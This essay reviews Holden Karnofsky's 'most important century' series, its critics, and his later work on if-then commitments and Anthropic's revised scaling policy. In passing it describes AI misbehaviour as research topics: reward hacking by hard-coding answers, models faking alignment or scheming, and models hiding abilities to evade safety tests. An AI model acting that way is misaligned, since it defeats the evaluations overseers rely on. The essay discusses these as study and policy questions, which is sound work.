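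We can't tell from surveys how many others there were. In the 2024 survey, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else. 80,000 Hours wrote in an undated post that people in the movement had most often first heard of effective altruism through personal contact, and next most often through 80,000 Hours, which ranked ahead of books, articles and blog posts combined. These figures make it doubtful that a blog series was the main way people got involved, but they are about effective altruism rather than AI safety. The survey categories also overlap. 80,000 Hours has its own guide to Karnofsky's series, so someone who found the series there might credit 80,000 Hours, or the friend who sent the link, instead of the series.

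Some readers wrote essays in reply, and a prize website offered $500 for them. Its judges wanted at least about 1,000 words criticising, commenting on or extending the series. They set no deadline and expected to pay for most good-faith attempts, so a prize was weak evidence of quality. Entrants could also explain what they were going to do about the argument, or make a first attempt at a strategy for the century. The judges' example of a strategy essay was by Toby Tremlett, who argued that it is very important to understand whether digital people would be conscious, which is more a question for researchers than advice for an ordinary reader. They also pointed entrants to Karnofsky's own list of open research questions. Their example of criticism was an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the economy might "simmer" instead of collapsing, stagnating or exploding.

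### Is the premise too vague?

The most thorough criticism came from a researcher who had read drafts of the series as a newcomer to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was startled that very clever colleagues seemed to accept such a large claim on the basis of informal arguments. The critic wrote that Karnofsky never gives a test for what would make a century the most important, and that he mixes his definitions with his reasons for thinking this century fits them. This makes him hard to refute, because a supporter can respond to an attack on one version of the claim by retreating to a vaguer one. Karnofsky does something like this himself when he writes that he would still think the general idea right even if he were wrong about the "most important century".

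The critic also thought the many vivid details made the story feel more likely, although each extra thing that has to be true makes it less likely. By repeatedly calling his own view "wild", Karnofsky may also reduce the scepticism that a wild view deserves.

One defender replied that Karnofsky was writing accessible blog posts, not a philosophy paper, and that it would be more useful to build the strongest version of his argument and then show its flaws. Another commenter thought Karnofsky should lay out the case clearly himself, because he was asking readers to change their estimate so much. If civilization could last for billions of years, the chance that any given century is the most important is below one in ten million. Karnofsky ends up at around one in five for this century. His evidence therefore has to raise the odds from about 0.0000001 to 0.25, a factor of 2.5 million.

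The objection is fair, but the number overstates how much evidence is needed. Suppose the decisive century has to come before civilization spreads out and settles into a lasting form, say within the first thousand centuries. Since we know we live in that period, the chance that the decisive century is ours rises to one in a thousand, and the evidence about AI has to multiply the odds by only about 250. But this assumes that something will eventually settle the future for good, and a reader who doubts that has no reason to accept the higher starting chance.

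The defence that these were only blog posts is a good reason not to fault Karnofsky for lacking a philosopher's definitions. It is weaker when readers rely on the series to decide whether to change careers, or when people recommend it as a standard introduction to AI safety, which the critic complained was happening.

The argument of *Call to Vigilance* can hold even if much of this criticism is right. The only probabilities Karnofsky gives in it are for transformative AI, and as another commenter pointed out, "transformative AI is coming this century" is a different claim from "this is the most important century". If several more upheavals as big as the industrial revolution lie between us and a stable galactic civilization, the second claim could become ten times less likely without affecting the first. An entrant in a different essay competition in 2022 dismissed the "most important century"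 as prophecy, arguing that every century is the most important so far, but still agreed with the call to vigilance. That agreement gives Karnofsky little support, because the entrant thought people had needed vigilance ever since they were hunter-gatherers, which is no reason to study AI in particular.

To act on the call, readers need to think transformative AI reasonably likely, and how likely depends on what they would give up. A two-minute form is worth filling in even if the chance is very small, but several years of retraining require a higher one. When Klein asked Karnofsky what would be left of his view if this kind of AI proved impossible, he said that the future would look "a lot more normal", though he would still want people to be ready for strange things. By 2026 the evidence for transformative AI was much stronger than in 2021, but the claim that this century will settle the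 future permanently remained about as speculative. Someone who expects transformative AI but doesn't accept that claim has good reason to learn about AI and look for useful work, but rather less reason to feel sick at the prospect.

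## How Karnofsky's later writing filled in the missing actions

Five months after *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky explained what he would need to know before he could tell people what to do. His advice became more specific over the next four years, partly because AI systems improved enough for people to experiment on them, and partly because he came to require less certainty before acting.

### Research questions and nearcasting

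In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), Karnofsky estimated that fewer than 20 people had full-time jobs working on questions like how hard alignment will be. He thought a well-argued best guess would be very valuable, because funders could then spend heavily on either coordination or speeding up the labs and countries most likely to act wisely. So he was asking researchers to help him choose between the caution and competition frames.

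He also asked what result in alignment research would deserve a $1 billion prize, and which research was both relevant to the hardest parts of the problem and easy for a newcomer to join. He thought very little work met both conditions.

Readers could test whether they were suited to this. Karnofsky suggested picking a question, reading enough to get started, and setting aside a day for it. Anyone who couldn't manage two hours of focused work after a few tries could reasonably stop. Those who could should try to free up four weeks and put in at least 60 hours. He expected most people to drop out early, but thought a talented generalist with no background in computer science could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year. (This was partly a comment on how small the field was.)

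Later in 2022 he tried a method of his own called *nearcasting*, which means working out what to do on the assumption that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. Karnofsky named it after "nowcasting", in which forecasters estimate who would win an election held today. It is easier to picture a company building powerful AI next year than in some unknown decade, and if AI does come that soon, people will have the least time to think. One reader objected that the name borrowed credibility from election and weather forecasters, who can check their predictions. Karnofsky conceded that nearcasting offered only weak feedback, since you can only repeat the exercise and see how your conclusions change.

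Karnofsky's main scenario imagined a company, Magma, with good reason to believe it could build something like PASTA within a year. Magma trains its AI, roughly, by giving a thumbs up or down to the AI's work on many different tasks. He also assumed that Magma could hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor releasing a similar one first. With that lead, Magma would give up fairly little by being cautious. By 2026, when he was rewriting a real company's safety policy, he no longer thought careful developers had such a lead.

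### Advice for particular people

Karnofsky published three advice posts within two weeks in February 2023. *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023) recommended information security jobs, to reduce the chance that powerful AI leaks. People could start in junior roles, probably without knowing much about AI.

In *What AI companies can do today to help* (2023), Karnofsky advised companies to discuss in advance what would make them stop training more powerful models. He also wanted them to warn employees and investors early, because it would be hard to hold back a profitable product while angry shareholders asked about the value of their equity. Companies could make public commitments too, but he thought these should "generally be non-binding", since nobody can predict the future in enough detail.

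Karnofsky was nervous about governments because, as he argued in *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023), they find it harder than companies to abandon rules that no longer make sense, and they lean too far towards the competition frame. Beyond avoiding premature action and building expertise, his main recommendation was that they gather intelligence on AI in other countries. A government needs to know if a rival is close to deploying something dangerous, and knowing that no rival is could keep it from racing needlessly.

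Karnofsky recommended these actions without a breakthrough in strategic clarity, while experts still disagreed wildly about the risk of misaligned AI. He had changed his view of how much an action had to accomplish to be worth taking, as he explained later that year in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). You need a *plan*, he wrote, when you will almost certainly fail unless several specific things go right. He thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety barely grew, so he preferred a *playbook*, a set of measures that each help a little if they go a little well, even if people neglect the others.

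| Measure | What modest progress might look like | A worry about it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Researchers catch an AI that seemed to have stopped misbehaving but was looking for chances to do it secretly | AI may quickly become much more powerful than its supervisors |
| Standards and monitoring | Top labs agree not to release an AI that could copy itself and survive in the wild without strong assurances of security and alignment | Careful labs slow down and careless ones overtake them |
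| A successful, careful lab | A lab earns money for safety work and sets practices that others copy | Its leaders may always find a reason to keep racing |
| Information security | A few excellent security staff make it difficult and unreliable for a state to steal a powerful AI | Stopping a determined state may be hopeless |

The playbook makes sense if the starting odds are decent. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain without dramatic improvements will see little value in small ones. Karnofsky said he was publishing partly so that such people could show him where he went wrong.

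Of Karnofsky's measures, running a careful AI lab fits worst with his emphasis on caution, and he said it had the biggest potential downside. In 2023 he thought such a lab could avoid speeding up AI much by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals already had. Two years later he told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic should "care a lot about winning the race", which is a large change for anyone who had accepted the idea of a careful lab on the original terms.

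### Writing down what would trigger action

After this, Karnofsky spent most of his time on standards. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, to develop the *responsible scaling policy*, a company's published policy linking its models' abilities to required protections. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Karnofsky announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy to study which AI abilities could lead to catastrophe, how to spot them early, and what protections they would require.

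These policies were originally built on *if-then commitments*. If a model has ability X, protection Y must be in place, and the company will delay releasing or developing the model if Y isn't ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which Karnofsky wrote, works through the example of an AI that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons:

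1. The company names the ability that triggers the commitment. Here, it is advising a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
2. It names the protections. Even a determined user must reliably fail to get this advice from the model. Terrorists must also be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse.
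3. It tests its models for the ability. In an ideal experiment, novices with basic equipment would try to build the weapon, some with the AI's help and some without. Since nobody can safely run that, companies mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on those probably can't guide someone through the whole job.
4. If a model has the ability and the protections aren't ready, the company must not release the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when the tests show that the ability is getting close.

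In 2021 Karnofsky asked readers to stay alert without telling them exactly what to look for. A company with an if-then commitment has to decide in advance what to look for and what it will do if it finds it. People can also make such a commitment without agreeing on when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability is decades away can still sign up, expecting to do little for now except run tests.

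By September 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published policies of roughly this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar by early 2025. The details varied. Google DeepMind listed abilities and protections but would match them case by case, which leaves a lot of room for judgment when a deadline is close.

That December, Karnofsky (2024) followed up with a longer piece on which abilities should serve as triggers. A few days later, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he argued for releasing risk policies early and then improving them, as AI companies do with their products. This was sensible advice for a young field, but it fits awkwardly with a promise to stop, which people value largely because it is hard to revise.

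A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, raises a related problem by suggesting that if people had written triggers in 2020, one would have been an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done this, or come close, and companies have carried on. Deception by a fairly weak model in a test may well be less alarming than people in 2020 would have imagined, but a company under pressure can say the same about almost any trigger once it occurs.

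### Projects with visible results

In January 2024 Karnofsky wrote that it had been hard to point to concrete opportunities two years before, and that this was changing. By July 2025, when he had been working at Anthropic for about six months, he was much more emphatic. He told 80,000 Hours that the "lamest part" of the "most important century" series was its answer to the question of what to do. He summed up *Call to Vigilance* as "I don't have any actions for you", and said that readers could follow the news and wait for something to happen. (This is a little harsh, since the post also told them to build relevant skills and meet people.)

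In the same interview he listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on. He called them *well-scoped object-level work*, meaning concrete projects that reduce AI risk and visibly succeed or fail. Around 2016, people who wanted to help mostly theorised about alignment or tried to persuade others to care. At Open Philanthropy, he said, telling a colleague they had done a good job was just expressing an opinion, because almost nothing anyone did had a measurable result.

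One project concerns *reward hacking*, in which an AI does whatever makes it look as though it has completed a task. An AI asked to write an app might write the expected answers directly into the code. Researchers can try telling the model during training that such tricks are fine, then telling it in real use that they are not. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to disobey. Karnofsky said this apparently works to some extent, and that researchers can measure whether the cheating goes down.

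Other researchers train models to scheme, or to be secretly loyal to someone, and then look for ways to detect and correct that behavior. A third project is to find out whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is. This matters for if-then commitments because a model that hides a dangerous ability during testing won't trigger them.

AI progress had made all this possible. Older systems weren't capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways, and Karnofsky used to fund alignment research without expecting much from it. Now he wanted to "shovel people into it, shovel money into it". It was the kind of research he had been looking for in 2022, which newcomers could join without adopting someone else's worldview.

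Karnofsky still did not know how hard alignment is, though. A team can see that its model cheats less often, but he acknowledged that the model may have become better at hiding it. He thought current systems were still clumsy enough for researchers to put some limits on that worry. Even a project that clearly works can turn out badly for the world. The list also reflects his position at a company in which he has a financial stake, and he said it covered only what he knew about.

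### Anthropic's apparent promise to pause

Karnofsky also told 80,000 Hours that the next generation of responsible scaling policies should drop "some of this unilateral pause stuff". Anthropic did so in February 2026, with version 3 of its policy. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the drafting. He defended it at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

The old policy matched levels of AI ability with required protections, and many people took it to mean that Anthropic would stop if the protections weren't ready, whatever other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it plans to do alone. It recommends strict standards for everyone, ideally enforced by governments. Anthropic itself publishes a "Roadmap" of safety goals and regular "Risk Reports" on how dangerous its models are.

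Karnofsky thought the old approach had worked when its targets were ambitious but achievable. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he believed this would not have happened without something like the policy. But people generally understood the next level to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. He compared setting targets to running five kilometres, where he would get a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

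The threat of a pause also put pressure on the people assessing the risk, even though the policy was meant to make companies look honestly at danger. If they declared that a model had crossed the line, the company might have to stop, so they had a strong incentive to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky didn't think they had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself.

His most important argument is about what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can't make a strong case that a risk is either low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in the grey zone would have little evidence to show anyone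 else. Karnofsky expected it to look "deluded and over-alarmist", and expected some competitors not far behind to see the pause as an opportunity. He thought a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, and had a private document about when, but he did not trust himself to define those circumstances in advance.

Some readers thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and quoted a public exchange with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher there. Hubinger replied that he had been describing the policy's clear conditions for a pause and had not said that the policy would never change. The commenter compared this to a website that assures users it will never share their private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them. Another critic said that people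 had made career decisions based on the commitment. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

Karnofsky and Hubinger both answered that regulation had been the aim. Karnofsky wrote that he had wanted the policies to make companies work harder on protections, to try out rules that governments could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He said a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. Hubinger said the original approach relied heavily on the policies turning into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely, so the new version relied on transparency instead.

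The record mostly supports Karnofsky's account of what he intended. He had recommended non-binding commitments in February 2023, and in his 2024 essay on if-then commitments he suggested "escape clauses" for a company whose less careful rivals were close to overtaking it. But he also wrote in that essay that Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment as needed, so outsiders had good reason to believe it had made that commitment. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave.

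The old escape clause was also more demanding than the new one. Under METR's original suggestion, a company that carried on because of its rivals would have to tell its employees, its board and the government explicitly that its work was no longer safe. Under version 3, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, including how it compares with competitors and what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation. Karnofsky considers the older language too dire when nobody can prove how large the risk is. He seems right about the evidence, but the old clause was supposed to cause alarm, and a company can write a careful report about uncertain risks without alarming anyone.

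The critics reason from the caution frame. They value a promise to slow down because a company will want to break it when rivals get close. Karnofsky also wants the world to go slower, but his case against one company pausing alone depends on a claim from the competition frame, that it matters whether careful or careless companies are ahead. He even argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. His 2021 warning about the appeal of the competition frame is a reason to examine his argument closely, though it doesn't refute it.

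One commenter drew a much broader lesson, that "if-then commitments are dead" and people should campaign for immediate limits on AI development instead. Karnofsky agreed that there had been far less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped, but thought this was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause than against if-then commitments. Neither could point to a case in which a leading company had stopped for long and others had followed or moved ahead of it.
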